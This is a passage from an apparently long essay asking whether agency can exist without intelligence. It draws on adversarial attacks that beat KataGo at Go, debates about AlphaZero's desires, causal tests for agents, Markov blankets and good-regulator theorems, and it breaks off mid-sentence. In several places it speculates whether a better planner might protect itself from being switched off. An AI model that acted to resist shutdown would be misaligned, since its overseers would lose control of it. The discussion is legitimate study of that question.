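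| The same | A long ring, from a separately trained adversary | 81% at 512 visits, about 4% at 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | A ring on a crowded board | 78% at 65,536 visits |

With the defences in place, new attacks took more compute to find, and some of them failed once the program searched more. KataGo also learned to beat nearly every adversary it had trained against. But the defences did not protect it against small changes in the ring that make little difference to a human player.

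Later work has reduced the weakness but has not shown that it is gone. *ResTNet* (2024) combined the two types of network and reports a significant drop in the ring adversary's success rate, from an average of 70.44%. But this result concerns the original adversary, and Tseng and colleagues had already found that defending against a known attack is comparatively easy. They suggested training against a varied population of opponents might work better than self-play. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested methods of this kind in another two-player game. A program trained in a single-player setting was easier to exploit than almost all the programs trained by two-player methods, but a new opponent still learned to win more than half its games against every one of them.

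### A fragile goal or a gap in prediction?

These results could mean that KataGo is highly intelligent but has fragile goal persistence. It predicts the course of ordinary games better than any human, yet an opponent with little skill can stop it from winning. If so, the Go experiments separate intelligence from goal persistence within a single domain, which the plug example did not.

However, KataGo's own estimates during these games suggest that it failed to detect the danger, rather than detecting it and failing to act. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often didn't detect that it was losing until one move before the adversary captured the ring. Its moves were good given how its network evaluated the position, but that evaluation was wrong.

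David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested a mechanism in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. A convolutional network could count a group's liberties by passing partial totals from stone to stone. This works if the group branches like a tree, but in a large ring a total can travel all the way round and count the same liberties again, so the network overestimates the group's safety. In support, Wu reported that the errors disappeared when he edited positions to break the ring but kept the other tactical features.

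Convolution can't be the whole explanation, because the vision transformer has the same weakness. Wu also argued, including in the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, that large rings are so rare in ordinary play that self-play produces few examples to learn from, and the transformer result doesn't contradict this. He described the gift attack as a blind spot only two or three moves deep. The attack depends on a rule against repeating earlier positions, but the network's predictions in these positions did not change when he changed the rule.

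More search makes KataGo harder to beat, which also suggests that it loses because it fails to predict the adversary's attack. But increasing the search about 2,400-fold, from 4,096 visits to ten million, only lowers the adversary's win rate from about 97% to 72%. The network guides the search, so a network that misjudges rings will direct most of those visits to the wrong moves.

*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes a similar case in chess, a position in which White has extra pieces that can't accomplish anything. A human can easily tell that the game is a draw, but Stockfish misjudges it, even though its rating is more than 800 points above the human record.

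This evidence fits a gap in intelligence better than a lack of persistence, although the gap may be more than local. Wu pointed out that the number of possible ring situations is combinatorially large, and every defence so far has left some of them exploitable. A program with that many gaps may be less intelligent about Go than its record against humans suggests. The experiments show that strong average play does not guarantee strong play against the opponent best able to exploit the program's weaknesses. They don't show that intelligence and agency are separable in Go, because KataGo resists its opponent only by predicting and planning, so errors in its predictions also weaken its resistance.

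*When Actions Disappear* (2026) comes closer to separating them, because it restricts what a program can do rather than changing what it faces. An adversary removed some of the available actions from programs that had learned card games by self-play. In Leduc, a simplified form of poker, a trained program lost 0.58 on the paper's payoff measure when the removal began. Further training under the same restriction increased the loss to 2.65. A player without certain moves is at a disadvantage, and an opponent that is also learning can exploit it more and more, so the figures don't show how much of the loss was a failure to adapt that a better player could have avoided.

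### Does AlphaZero lack the right desires?

The objection remains that a sufficiently intelligent game program might eventually learn about the plug, and might then try to protect itself. Jebari and Lundborg (2020) argue in *Artificial Superintelligence and Its Limits* that AlphaZero would not learn about the plug, however good at chess it became.

Jebari and Lundborg start from a standard philosophical account of action, on which an agent needs both beliefs and desires. Beliefs are like a map and desires are like destinations, so improving a system's beliefs does not give it desires. A desire here is a disposition to take whatever actions the agent believes will bring something about, and it need not involve any feeling. They call an agent more general if it can act in a more diverse set of situations, so their "general agency" concerns breadth of action rather than resistance to disturbance.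 In this sense, a thermostat is a very specialized agent and a dog is a general one.

How broadly an agent can act depends on how productive its desires are, meaning how many different situations they can direct behaviour in. A rabbit's hunger is productive because it combines with different beliefs to produce different desires, such as a desire to eat salad when the rabbit believes there is some nearby. AlphaZero's desire to arrange the pieces on a digital board into a winning position can produce only narrower desires, such as to advance a particular pawn. Jebari and Lundborg distinguish this from a desire to win chess matches. A program with that desire and suitable beliefs about the world might try to persuade people to play against it.

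Jebari and Lundborg argue that an agent can't learn new desires the way it learns beliefs. It can look out of the window to check whether it is raining, but nothing it sees there can give it a desire for rain. It can derive a new desire only from desires it already has, unless a programmer, natural selection or some other external influence supplies one. Since narrow desires produce only narrower ones, making AlphaZero more intelligent can't turn it into a general agent. They use this conclusion to argue against a scenario they find in Bostrom's work, where agent-like behaviour emerges spontaneously from a powerful search process.

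Jebari and Lundborg consider an objection involving a machine that desires to produce pig iron from iron ore. At first it knows so little that its makers take it for a specialized tool. As it becomes more intelligent, it learns that there is ore under human settlements and starts planning to remove them. They accept that such a machine would be dangerous, but reply that its desire was productive from the beginning, so it was already a general agent before its growing intelligence made that apparent.

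Jebari and Lundborg define intelligence as the ability to change the world in accordance with one's desires, which allows them to call AlphaZero superintelligent with respect to chess. A published reply agrees that agency and intelligence need separating but rejects this way of doing it, because some desires take no thought to satisfy. If a rock had the goal of doing nothing, it would achieve that goal better than any human, so the definition would make it superintelligent in that respect. Defining intelligence as prediction and planning avoids this problem, since AlphaZero then has a great deal of intelligence and the rock has none.

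The more serious disagreement is about where desires come from. If an agent could acquire desires only from earlier ones, it could never acquire its first. The reply is that an agent can gain a desire in two ways: it can reason its way to a new means of achieving an old end, or something can modify the agent itself. For example, a program that learns to play the video game StarCraft may begin with random settings and no aim, but it plays to win after a training algorithm has adjusted those settings many times. In a sufficiently complex training environment, the same process might produce a general agent.

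Jebari and Lundborg could call the training algorithm an external influence, which their argument allows for. The dispute would then depend on whether the algorithm is part of the agent. A finished program with fixed settings does not gain new ends by calculating more chess moves, but a system that includes its own training algorithm might. According to the reply, Bostrom's own example was an evolutionary search, which is an optimization process of this second kind, so Jebari and Lundborg's argument may not apply to it.

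The conclusion holds for AlphaZero without a theory of desire. Self-play rewards only the results of board games, and the program's inputs and outputs are limited to the board. A parameter setting that helped it resist being unplugged would never win it an extra game, so training would not favour that setting. We can infer little from this about a system trained on a wide range of real tasks, where interruptions might affect its results. Whether planning would then give such a system a reason to protect itself is a separate question.

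### Systems that only predict

A weather model is a clearer case than a chess program, because it can predict a disturbance to itself. It calculates future winds and rainfall from present measurements. Suppose it correctly forecasts a storm that will flood the building where it runs. Unlike AlphaZero, which has no information about being unplugged, the weather model has the relevant information, at least about the storm. The forecast doesn't protect the computer, because the model's output isn't connected to pumps or flood barriers. Adding a map that shows the computer's location would only make the forecast more specific.

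A weather model predicts but does not choose actions, so it has only part of intelligence as defined here. A chess analysis program does both. It works out the consequences of possible moves and recommends one, but the user decides what to play. If the user ignores the advice and blunders, the program does not try to prevent the next blunder. It does nothing until the user asks another question, and it will help the other side just as well if asked. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* treats chess as a way to study AI systems that only give advice.

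Language models are harder to classify. In its first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text from what comes before. People pursuing goals wrote much of that text, so predicting it well can involve predicting what someone with a goal would do next. The model might continue a story in which a robot escapes being switched off, yet do nothing to keep itself running. But if another program carries out the model's text as commands, the goal-directed behaviour it predicted actually happens. Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a "Scientist AI" depends on keeping the prediction of such behaviour separate from the behaviour itself.

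Predicting well now is also different from continuing to predict well. A forecasting model with fixed settings becomes less accurate if the patterns it learned change, as a traffic model would after a city builds a new bridge. Someone has to collect new data, retrain the model, replace failed disks, and keep the power on. A predictor without agency can therefore be excellent for as long as people or other machines maintain it. Depending on them doesn't make it an agent, but its intelligence would not last long if they stopped.

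### Putting an agent together from separate parts

If advice can come from a system that does not pursue anything, the other things an agent needs might also come from separate systems. One analysis divides agency, in an ordinary sense broader than persistence, into four features:

- Goals are the things an agent is trying to achieve, such as having a cup of tea.
- Situational awareness is an understanding of the relevant circumstances, such as where the kettle is.
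- Planning capacity is the ability to choose actions that serve a given goal in a given situation.
- Implementation capacity is the ability to carry the actions out, for which the tea drinker has hands and legs.

People already combine goals and plans from different sources. A navigation app plans the route to a destination chosen by the driver, who still does the driving. A management consultant studies a company's situation and develops a plan to meet the client's goal. A doctor treating a patient in a coma provides almost everything except the goal, which comes from the patient's wishes. The analysis concludes that a system could offer useful plans for other people's goals without having goals of its own in any meaningful sense.

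That shows that the parts can lack agency, but not that the whole does. Suppose the driver finds a road closed, the app calculates another route, and the driver follows it to the destination. The app did not need to care where the car ended up, but the driver and app together kept pursuing the same outcome after a disturbance, and did so better than a driver with a fixed list of directions.

Suppose a delivery robot with no human driver has a file containing an address, a camera with software that works out its location, a planner that returns a route when called, and motors. If a controlling program gets one route from the planner and sends it to the motors, the robot will stop at the first unexpected barrier. A few more lines of code could compare the robot's location with the address every second and request a new route whenever the old one fails. The planner is unchanged and still does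 nothing until it is called, but the robot as a whole now has goal persistence, which comes from the loop connecting its parts.

The example shows that someone can greatly increase a system's agency without making any component more intelligent. The planner's quality still matters, however. The loop makes the robot respond to obstacles, but with a poor planner the robot might keep asking for new routes and driving into the same dead end. A better planner would get it past more kinds of obstacle.

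Like the thermostat, the robot does not resist a change of target or maintain itself. It drives to whatever address is in the file, and it recharges its battery only if a designer adds that task or a plan happens to include it.

The separation also depends on the planner having no aims of its own. This may be hard to ensure, even according to the analysis that proposes the four features. People can often plan for goals they don't share, as when they work out how a burglar might enter their house. But training a machine to be a strong general planner might also give it some goal-directed tendencies that could distort its plans. The delivery robot would then have a second source of persistence, which its designer could not remove by deleting the loop.

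## Does the answer depend on where the system's boundary is drawn?

A strong chess program is very persistent in pursuing a win against its opponent's moves, but it does nothing when someone tries to unplug it. These judgements are compatible because they concern different disturbances, but they make it hard to say how much agency the program has.

One argument for drawing the boundary at the board is that the program's only inputs and outputs are moves, so testing how it responds to being unplugged would be like testing a thermostat by changing the humidity. An argument for including the room is that the program needs power to win. Neither argument shows that one boundary is correct for every purpose, since an opponent needs to know how the program plays and an operator needs to know whether it will let someone switch it off.

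Whichever frame we choose, though, we have to use it for both properties. The plug example rates the program's intelligence on the board and its agency in the room. Using one frame at a time changes the result:

| System and frame | Prediction and planning | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Chess program, on the board | High | High, against ordinary opponents |
| Chess program, in the room | None | None |
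| Chess analysis program, in its user's game | High | None |
| Thermostat, for room temperature | None | High, within the heater's limits |

The chess program is therefore not an example of intelligence without agency in either frame. The analysis program is a better example, because it works out the consequences of moves but does not override its user's blunders on the same board. Someone could reply that the analysis program's goal is to give good advice, not to win, and that it pursues this goal reliably. So choosing a frame means choosing a goal as well as a boundary.

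### Four choices behind a verdict

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any measurement of agency depends on a frame. They define agency as the capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, and adapt the conditions that Barandiaran and colleagues proposed into four properties. They argue that deciding whether a system has any one of these properties requires a choice that the system itself doesn't determine.

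To treat a system as an individual, we have to choose where it ends. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a stick in a person's hand, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Similarly, if a learning program processes its observations with a neural network, we can draw the boundary around the whole network or only around its last few layers. That choice can change which policy counts as best for the program.

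A system must also be the source of its actions. A bird is the source of its wings' flapping, but a wall hit by a wrecking ball is not the source of its fall. Making this distinction precise requires a causal model, and the answer can depend on which variables are chosen for the model.

The third property is having a goal, but any behaviour fits some goal. One could say that a rock aims to roll downhill. Researchers face a formal version of this problem when they try to infer a system's rewards from its behaviour. If every outcome earns zero reward, all actions are equally good, so a reward of zero is consistent with anything the system does. To rule out such answers, we need a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals. Another, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is to ask whether it is useful to explain the system as pursuing a goal.

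Finally, an agent must adapt. A program that always plays the same move in the same position is adaptive if any change in its output counts, because it plays different moves in different positions, but not if the rule that links positions to moves has to change.

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. They argue philosophically, without formally defining a frame or offering a proof. They also leave open whether intelligence requires agency or agency requires intelligence.

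Their argument about goals is weaker if we can disturb the system instead of only watching it. In the earlier example, a heater stuck at 900 watts and a working thermostat both hold the room at 19°C in steady weather, so an observer could say that both have the goal of keeping it there. But when it turns colder outside, the room with the stuck heater cools far more. The assumed goal helps us predict what the thermostat will do but gives a wrong prediction for the stuck heater. Choosing a boundary is harder to avoid, because we have to decide what to disturb before running the test.

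### Relative or arbitrary?

Agency can be relative to how we draw the system's boundary without being arbitrary, just as velocity is relative to a frame of reference. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h in a train going 100 km/h moves at 5 km/h relative to the carriage and 105 km/h relative to the ground. Both figures are correct, and choosing the frame settles which one applies. Similarly, once we specify the system, the outcome, the disturbance and the period, the test for agency gives the same result whoever runs it. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) takes this position. Its definition of an agent depends on declared choices, including what counts as outside the system and how far ahead to look, but it denies that this makes agenthood an arbitrary effect of the observer. It compares systems only under matching choices.

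The comparison with velocity fails in two ways. First, we can convert the passenger's velocity from one frame to the other by adding 100, but we can't infer from the chess program's play what it will do about the plug. A single figure for its agency would therefore leave out more than a single figure for velocity does. Second, all steadily moving frames are equally good in physics, but some frames for agency are worse than others. Describing the rock as aiming to be a rock, for example, doesn't help anyone predict what it will do.

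### A causal test for agents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes identifying agents by experiment rather than by an observer's judgment of what looks like one. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow very well, but it isn't an agent because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

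They illustrate the test with a mouse on the middle one of three squares. The mouse can head left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose only 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

If the mouse heads left, its chance of reaching the cheese is 0.30. Suppose an experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left 90% of the time and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. The two chances swap, and the mouse starts heading left. It would also change direction if the ice made it slip the wrong way 75% of the time.

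The experimenter can then identify the mouse's goal. If its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse has no reason to respond to changes in the ice. This shows that reaching a particular square was only a means of getting the cheese.

A thermostat fails the test because, if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would turn the cooler on when the room was too cold, making the room colder. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known it would control a cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. Similarly, for most programs trained by trial and error, they count the training process as an agent but generally not the finished program, because its policy no longer changes.

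This kind of agency differs from persistence. A thermostat keeps the room warm despite draughts whether or not it passes the test, but it can't handle a change in the effects of its actions. Ashby's homeostat can, because it finds new settings after someone reverses a connection. It therefore seems to pass the test without predicting anything, which would make even this more demanding kind of agency possible without intelligence.

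The test's result still depends on which variables the experimenter chooses to include. If the experimenter leaves out the cheese, the test will identify the mouse's position as its goal. The choice of variables can also change the number of agents. Some learning programs combine an actor, which chooses actions, with a critic, which estimates how much reward each action will bring. A detailed model of such a program contains two agents, a critic that aims at accurate estimates and an actor that uses them to choose actions. A coarser model contains a single agent that aims at reward.

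Kenton and colleagues accept both models as accurate but reject a third, which treats the critic as the only agent, because it implies that the system isn't trying to influence the world or its reward. They also require a clear way to measure and change each variable. Their test needs a frame to find agents, but it can show that some frames are mistaken.

### Markov blankets

Another approach looks for the boundary in the statistics of the system. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens the inside of a system from the outside. If I stands for the variables inside, E for those outside and B for the blanket, the condition is

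$$P(I, E \mid B) = P(I \mid B)\,P(E \mid B)$$

If we know the state of the blanket, we learn nothing more about the inside by looking outside. A thermostat's blanket might consist of its temperature reading and its signal to the heater. Once we know both, knowing the weather doesn't help us infer the state of the thermostat's circuits.

Statisticians use Markov blankets to work out which variables they can ignore in an inference. Supporters of the free energy principle, a theory of how living things maintain themselves, also use them to mark the physical boundary between an organism and its surroundings. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2021) makes the main objection, which is that the second use doesn't follow from the first. Inferring a boundary in the world from a boundary in a researcher's model takes further philosophical premises. *The empire strikes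 back* (2021) replies that the two uses apply the same notion in different mathematical settings. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that the boundary is physical.

Blankets may also be uncommon in living things. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) points out that X-rays and gravity can affect neurons without passing through the senses. A strict blanket at the brain's sensory surface would rule this out. In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and Tschantz (2021) examined simple linear systems and found that the theory's requirements, which include a blanket, would be highly unusual for living things.

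Ramstead (2022), in *One person's modus ponens*, defends "soft" blankets, which let some influence through, and cites proofs that nearly all systems with enough variables have one. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) holds that essentially all physical systems have Markov blankets. That would include boulders, so having a blanket doesn't distinguish agents from other things. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) lets the blanket move, so it can follow a flame or an organism that exchanges matter with its surroundings. This helps to track an object, but it doesn't show that the object is an agent.

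A Markov blanket also doesn't determine which of the chess program's two frames to use. While the power stays on, the program's calculations and the rest of the room affect each other only through the moves going in and out. Pulling the plug stops the calculations without going through the moves, so a blanket that accounts for the plug has to include the power supply. Each boundary suits a different set of disturbances, and the equation doesn't specify which set to consider.

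### Is agency one thing?

Perhaps these methods need a frame because agency isn't a single property. Some writers argue that it isn't a natural kind, a category that reflects how the world is and not just what people find useful. On this view, calling something an agent summarizes several facts about it, such as whether it corrects errors, maintains its parts, plans ahead and resists changes to its goal. The summary works well for people, in whom these facts usually go together, but it could mislead us about machines. The philosopher Derek Parfit similarly argued that questions about whether someone remains the same person are questions about other facts, and that personal identity is a convenient way to describe them.

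If this is right, the question of whether agency is independent of intelligence may have no single answer. The thermostat can correct errors without prediction, but a system seems to need some way of anticipating a change to its goal in order to prevent it. Error correction would then be independent of intelligence, while goal protection would not. Once we knew this, there would be nothing further to discover about agency itself.

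*Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2025) describes agency as a profile with five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, direct impact on the world, long-term planning and acting for reasons. Direct impact on the world could be independent of intelligence, but long-term planning can't be, because this report defines it as part of intelligence.

One reply is that a category with blurred borders, such as a species, can still be useful in science, and that on a relaxed view this is enough to make it a natural kind. A stronger reply is that the properties that make up agency may occur together for a reason. Natural selection favours animals that can sense, correct errors, plan and keep themselves alive, and training might favour a similar combination in machines. Agency would then be a real cluster of properties with a common cause. But someone would have to show that training does this,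 and engineers can already build a delivery robot with some of these properties and not others.

Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, deny that anyone can locate or quantify agency in an individual. They think it emerges from social interactions and can vary with the observer. They also point out that calling a model an agent can shift blame away from the company that made it. This is plausible as an account of how people apply the word, but whether a delivery robot gets past a barrier doesn't depend on what anyone calls it.

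### Agency without intelligence

Whether current AI has agency without intelligence can depend entirely on how the two terms are defined. *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (Floridi, 2023) argues that language models such as ChatGPT can act successfully without being intelligent. Floridi describes their agency as the ability to make a difference and to learn to make a better one. A sea wave makes a difference but can't learn, so it lacks this kind of agency. For Floridi, intelligence involves understanding, reflecting and grasping what something means. He thinks language models have none of it, because they process the form of a text statistically and not its meaning.

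Under the definitions used here, the same chatbot fits almost the opposite description. It predicts text very well, which is at least part of intelligence, but when nobody is using it, it does nothing to keep itself or a conversation going. Floridi and someone who called it intelligent but passive could agree about everything it does. People can also share a verdict but mean different things by it. Hafez and Nazeri share Floridi's verdict on current AI, but part of what they find missing is a system's monitoring of its own learning.

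Floridi's examples include a chatbot that couldn't name the only daughter of Laura's mother, though he noted that this error had disappeared by the time he wrote. Better answers need not change his conclusion, since he can attribute any correct answer to statistics. But if correct answers aren't evidence of understanding, wrong answers can't be the main evidence that a chatbot lacks understanding, because people who understand a question also make mistakes.

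Critics dispute both parts of Floridi's claim that artificial systems have agency without intelligence. Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, denies that language models lack intelligence and questions whether they are agents. Van Lier would reserve the word "agent" for systems that act autonomously and can have things be "up to" them. *Transforming Agency* (2024) also denies that language models are autonomous agents, and warns against describing them as agency without intelligence. Wong (2025) objects that Floridi and many others simply assume that artificial systems can act.

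### Which disagreements are about words?

A dispute is verbal if both sides expect the same result from every test and disagree only about what to call it. The dispute over whether a thermostat is an agent is largely verbal. Both sides can agree that it restores the room's temperature, doesn't repair itself, and fails if someone replaces the heater with a cooler. Whether the chess program is "really" persistent also becomes a verbal question once we specify whether we mean on the board or in the room. Which of the two we should examine depends on what we need to know.

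The disagreement with Floridi is only partly about the meaning of "intelligence". We can decide to use the word for prediction and planning, but we still wouldn't know whether a system that predicts text well also understands it.

Other questions remain after we fix the terms and the frame. Experiments can measure how large a disturbance a particular system can withstand. Whether any system could withstand a much wider range of disturbances without a model of the world is partly a question for mathematical proof. We also do not yet know whether a system that gets better at planning will begin to protect itself from being switched off.

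## Does holding out against a wider range of disturbances require a model of the world?

Ashby's law of requisite variety limits what any regulator can do, with or without a model. Suppose a regulator faces eight equally likely disturbances and has only two possible responses. Suppose also that if it always gave the same response, the eight disturbances would lead to eight different outcomes. Any one outcome can then come from at most two disturbances, one for each response, so the regulator can't reduce the outcomes to fewer than four. With eight responses it might reduce them to one. In terms of entropy H, which measures uncertainty in bits, the law is

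$$H(\text{outcomes}) \ge H(\text{disturbances}) - H(\text{responses})$$

Eight equally likely disturbances have an entropy of three bits, and two responses have at most one bit. The outcomes therefore have an entropy of at least two bits, as much as four equally likely outcomes.

A wider range of disturbances therefore requires a wider range of responses, but the law doesn't specify how the regulator chooses among them. Choosing at random wouldn't help, so the regulator needs some signal that depends on the disturbance. The heated room meets these requirements without a model, because a single thermometer provides the signal and the heater's adjustable output provides the range of responses. Nor does each disturbance need its own response, since the same one deals with a draught and a cold object that cool the room equally.

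### Must a good regulator be a model?

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby published a theorem in a paper boldly titled *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. According to *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, more than 1,700 works have cited the paper, but people still debate whether it proves the claim in its title.

In Conant and Ashby's set-up, the regulator sees the exact state of a system and picks a response. The state and the response together determine the outcome. A regulator is good if it minimizes the outcome's entropy, making the outcome as predictable as possible. The theorem states that the simplest good regulators always give the same response to the same state.

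To see why, suppose there are only two outcomes, A and B, and A happens 60% of the time. In one state, which occurs 20% of the time, the regulator tosses a coin between a response that leads to A and one that leads to B. If it always chose A in that state, A would happen 70% of the time, and the entropy would fall from 0.97 bits to 0.88. Tossing a coin between different outcomes is therefore never best. A good regulator could toss a coin between two responses that lead to the same outcome, but the simplest one doesn't, because the toss adds complexity without lowering the entropy.

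Conant and Ashby call the result a model because it assigns a response to each state of the system. This is a very weak sense of the word, since the response could be the same in every state, as Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models*. The word "every" in Conant and Ashby's title is also wrong, because the theorem covers only regulators without needless complexity. The theorem also assumes a single choice made with full knowledge, and *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) notes that agents with memory and limited senses don't meet these conditions.

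John Wentworth's essay *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) calls the paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he has seen in mathematics. His main repair makes the regulator's task harder by giving it incomplete information about the system and requiring it to choose what to store before it receives one of many possible payoffs to maximize. The regulator is like a guard who watches a street knowing that someone will later ask one unspecified question about it. If the possible questions are varied enough, the guard can't safely forget anything relevant. If the payoffs are varied enough, the regulator likewise has to store the probability of each state of the system, given what it observed.

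This is much closer to what people usually mean by a model, but the regulator needs one because its goals vary. A thermostat has only one goal, so the repaired theorem doesn't apply to it. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* relaxes a different assumption by allowing chance to affect the outcome. This broadens the original result but keeps its weak sense of "model".

### Reading beliefs into a thermostat

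Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version of the theorem that covers every regulator, including those with limited senses. They describe an agent and its environment as two machines that affect each other in steps. An observer chooses which combined states of the two count as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set R of good states that the pair never leaves once inside.

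For example, suppose a room warms by one degree per step when the heating is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off. After each step, a thermostat measures the temperature and switches the heating on at 19°C or below and off at 20°C or above. If the room starts at 18°C or 19°C with the heating on, or at 20°C or 21°C with it off, the temperature stays between 18°C and 21°C forever. These four combinations form a set R.

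The observer can now attribute beliefs to the thermostat. When its internal state is x, it "believes" that the environment is in one of the states that R pairs with x:

$$\psi(x) = \{\,y : (x,y) \in R\,\}$$

When the heating is on, the thermostat "believes" that the room is at 18 or 19. Its beliefs also change as a reasonable person's would. Someone who knew that the room was at 18 or 19 and turned on the heating would expect 19 or 20 next. If the thermometer then showed 20, this person would conclude that the room was at 20. The thermostat would switch to "off", the state that stands for "20 or 21". The interpretation allows the thermostat's belief to be less precise than the person's, as long as it includes every temperature the room might be at.

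Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute beliefs to it that update consistently and always imply that its goal is satisfied. The proof is short because the two descriptions are equivalent. The joint state of agent and environment stays within a chosen set exactly when the beliefs defined by that set never exclude the environment's true state. The theorem also applies when the good states concern the agent's own body, so it covers self-maintenance as well as goal persistence, though the beliefs are still about the environment.

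The theorem holds without exceptions because the beliefs may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one internal state, so its "belief" about the door never changes, however complicated R is. The theorem also applies to a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue, but it does not imply that a wider range of disturbances makes the beliefs less trivial. An observer could also choose a different R for the same thermostat and so attribute different beliefs to it. The proof covers only deterministic systems that change in steps, and Virgo and colleagues say that extending it to systems with randomness is not straightforward.

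### Cancelling a disturbance completely

The internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved for linear control systems in 1976, makes a more specific claim. It concerns controllers that eliminate an error completely, whereas the simple controller in the heated room always left a small shortfall. Adding integral control removes the shortfall. The controller changes the heater's output u at a rate proportional to the current error:

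$$\frac{du}{dt} = k\,(T_{\text{target}} - T)$$

The heater's output stops changing only when the room is exactly at its target temperature. If the target is 20°C and the room loses 100 watts for each degree it is warmer than the outside, the output settles at 1,000 watts when it is 10°C outside and at 2,000 watts when it is 0°C, provided the heater can supply that much.

Once the error is zero, the controller's input no longer carries information about the cold outside, but its output still has to match the constant heat loss. An integrator can do this because it holds its last value when its input is zero. It reproduces the form of the disturbance in the sense that both stay constant. It doesn't contain the disturbance's size in advance, because feedback sets the level it holds.

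An integrator can't fully cancel a disturbance of another form. Suppose the outdoor temperature falls steadily by one degree an hour, so the room needs an extra 100 watts every hour. If the integrator adds 50 watts an hour for each degree of shortfall, it keeps up only when the room is two degrees too cold. A daily rise and fall in temperature requires an oscillator inside the controller, with a period of 24 hours:

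$$\frac{d^2v}{dt^2} + \omega^2 v = T_{\text{target}} - T, \qquad \omega = \frac{2\pi}{24\ \text{hours}}$$

When the error on the right is zero, v keeps swinging once a day, and the controller can use it to cancel the swing outside. Francis and Wonham showed that, in general, a controller can cancel a disturbance completely, and keep doing so after small changes in the system it controls, only if it contains a copy of the process that generates the disturbance.

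The last condition excludes a controller that calculates the heat loss from an outdoor thermometer. Such a controller needs no integrator or oscillator, but if someone opens a window and doubles the rate of heat loss, it will still supply 1,000 watts when it is 10°C outside, and the room will settle at 15°C.

The principle's requirement of complete cancellation matters even more. A controller that reduces each deviation tenfold turns a slow five-degree swing into a half-degree swing. If half a degree does no harm, the system does not need an oscillator. Organisms and machines can usually survive within a range of conditions, so the principle does not show that they need internal models to persist.

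The oscillator does make a narrow kind of prediction. If the thermometer stuck at exactly 20°C, the controller would continue to turn the heating up and down on its daily schedule, and the room would stay comfortable until the weather pattern changed. The simple controller could not do this. But the oscillator predicts only one kind of change, and it doesn't compare possible actions. To cover a wider range of disturbances this way, the designer must add a component for each new form, and a disturbance that follows no fixed rule has no pattern to copy.

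### Responding correctly the first time

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that if an agent makes good decisions after many different changes to its environment, without retraining, those decisions contain enough information to reconstruct a causal model of the environment. Such a model specifies which variables affect which others and with what probabilities.

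The condition is that the agent's regret must be at most δ after every change. Regret is the difference between the average payoff of the best possible policy and that of the agent's policy. The changes include setting any variable to a fixed value, shifting its values, and choosing at random between several such changes. The agent knows which change has occurred.

To see how decisions reveal a model, consider a grower who decides each evening whether to cover a crop. Covering costs 1 and saves 4 if there is frost, so it pays if the chance of frost is above 25%. We want to know p, the chance of frost under a clear sky. Suppose we can ensure a clear sky, and can also rule out frost altogether with heaters. We tell the grower that tonight there will be a clear sky without heaters with probability q, and that otherwise the heaters will be on. The chance of frost is then pq, so the best decision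 changes where

$$pq = 0.25$$

If the grower covers the crop whenever q is above 0.625 and leaves it uncovered below that, p must be 0.25/0.625, or 40%. We can work this out from the grower's decisions and the payoffs, without observing any frost. If the same procedure gives 10% for a cloudy sky, we also know that the sky affects the frost.

A less careful grower, with a regret of at most 0.1, might change decisions anywhere between about 0.56 and 0.69, so our estimate of p could range from 36% to 44%. Richens and Everitt prove that when the regret is small, the error in the reconstructed model grows in proportion to it. If an agent has no regret, its decisions reveal the whole model of everything that influences its payoff, except in rare cases where the numbers cancel out, but with some regret they may not reveal weak causal links.

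The proof only covers tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't influence the conditions that determine its reward. Protecting a crop from frost qualifies, because covering the crop doesn't affect whether there is frost. But a heater changes the temperature it is supposed to control, so the theorem doesn't cover the heated room or most other control problems. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases, since the assumption mainly simplifies the proof. The proof also requires the agent to have low regret under a very large set of changes. For a smaller set, they expect that the agent's decisions would still reveal some causal knowledge, but less.

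Ashby's homeostat recovers from disturbances by trial and error, without a causal model. This doesn't contradict Richens and Everitt's theorem, which gives the agent no chance to retrain, because the homeostat performs badly until it finds a setting that works. If the first error may be fatal, the system has to respond correctly at once, and under the theorem's conditions its responses must then contain the relevant causal knowledge. This is the best argument that persisting through quickly fatal disturbances requires a model.

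### Pursuing many goals

The 2025 paper by Richens and colleagues keeps the environment the same and varies the goal. Its agents do influence their environment, and they can be given sequences of tasks, such as fixing a machine or else finding an engineer and reporting the fault. The number of steps in the longest sequence is the depth n. The condition is that for every goal up to that depth,

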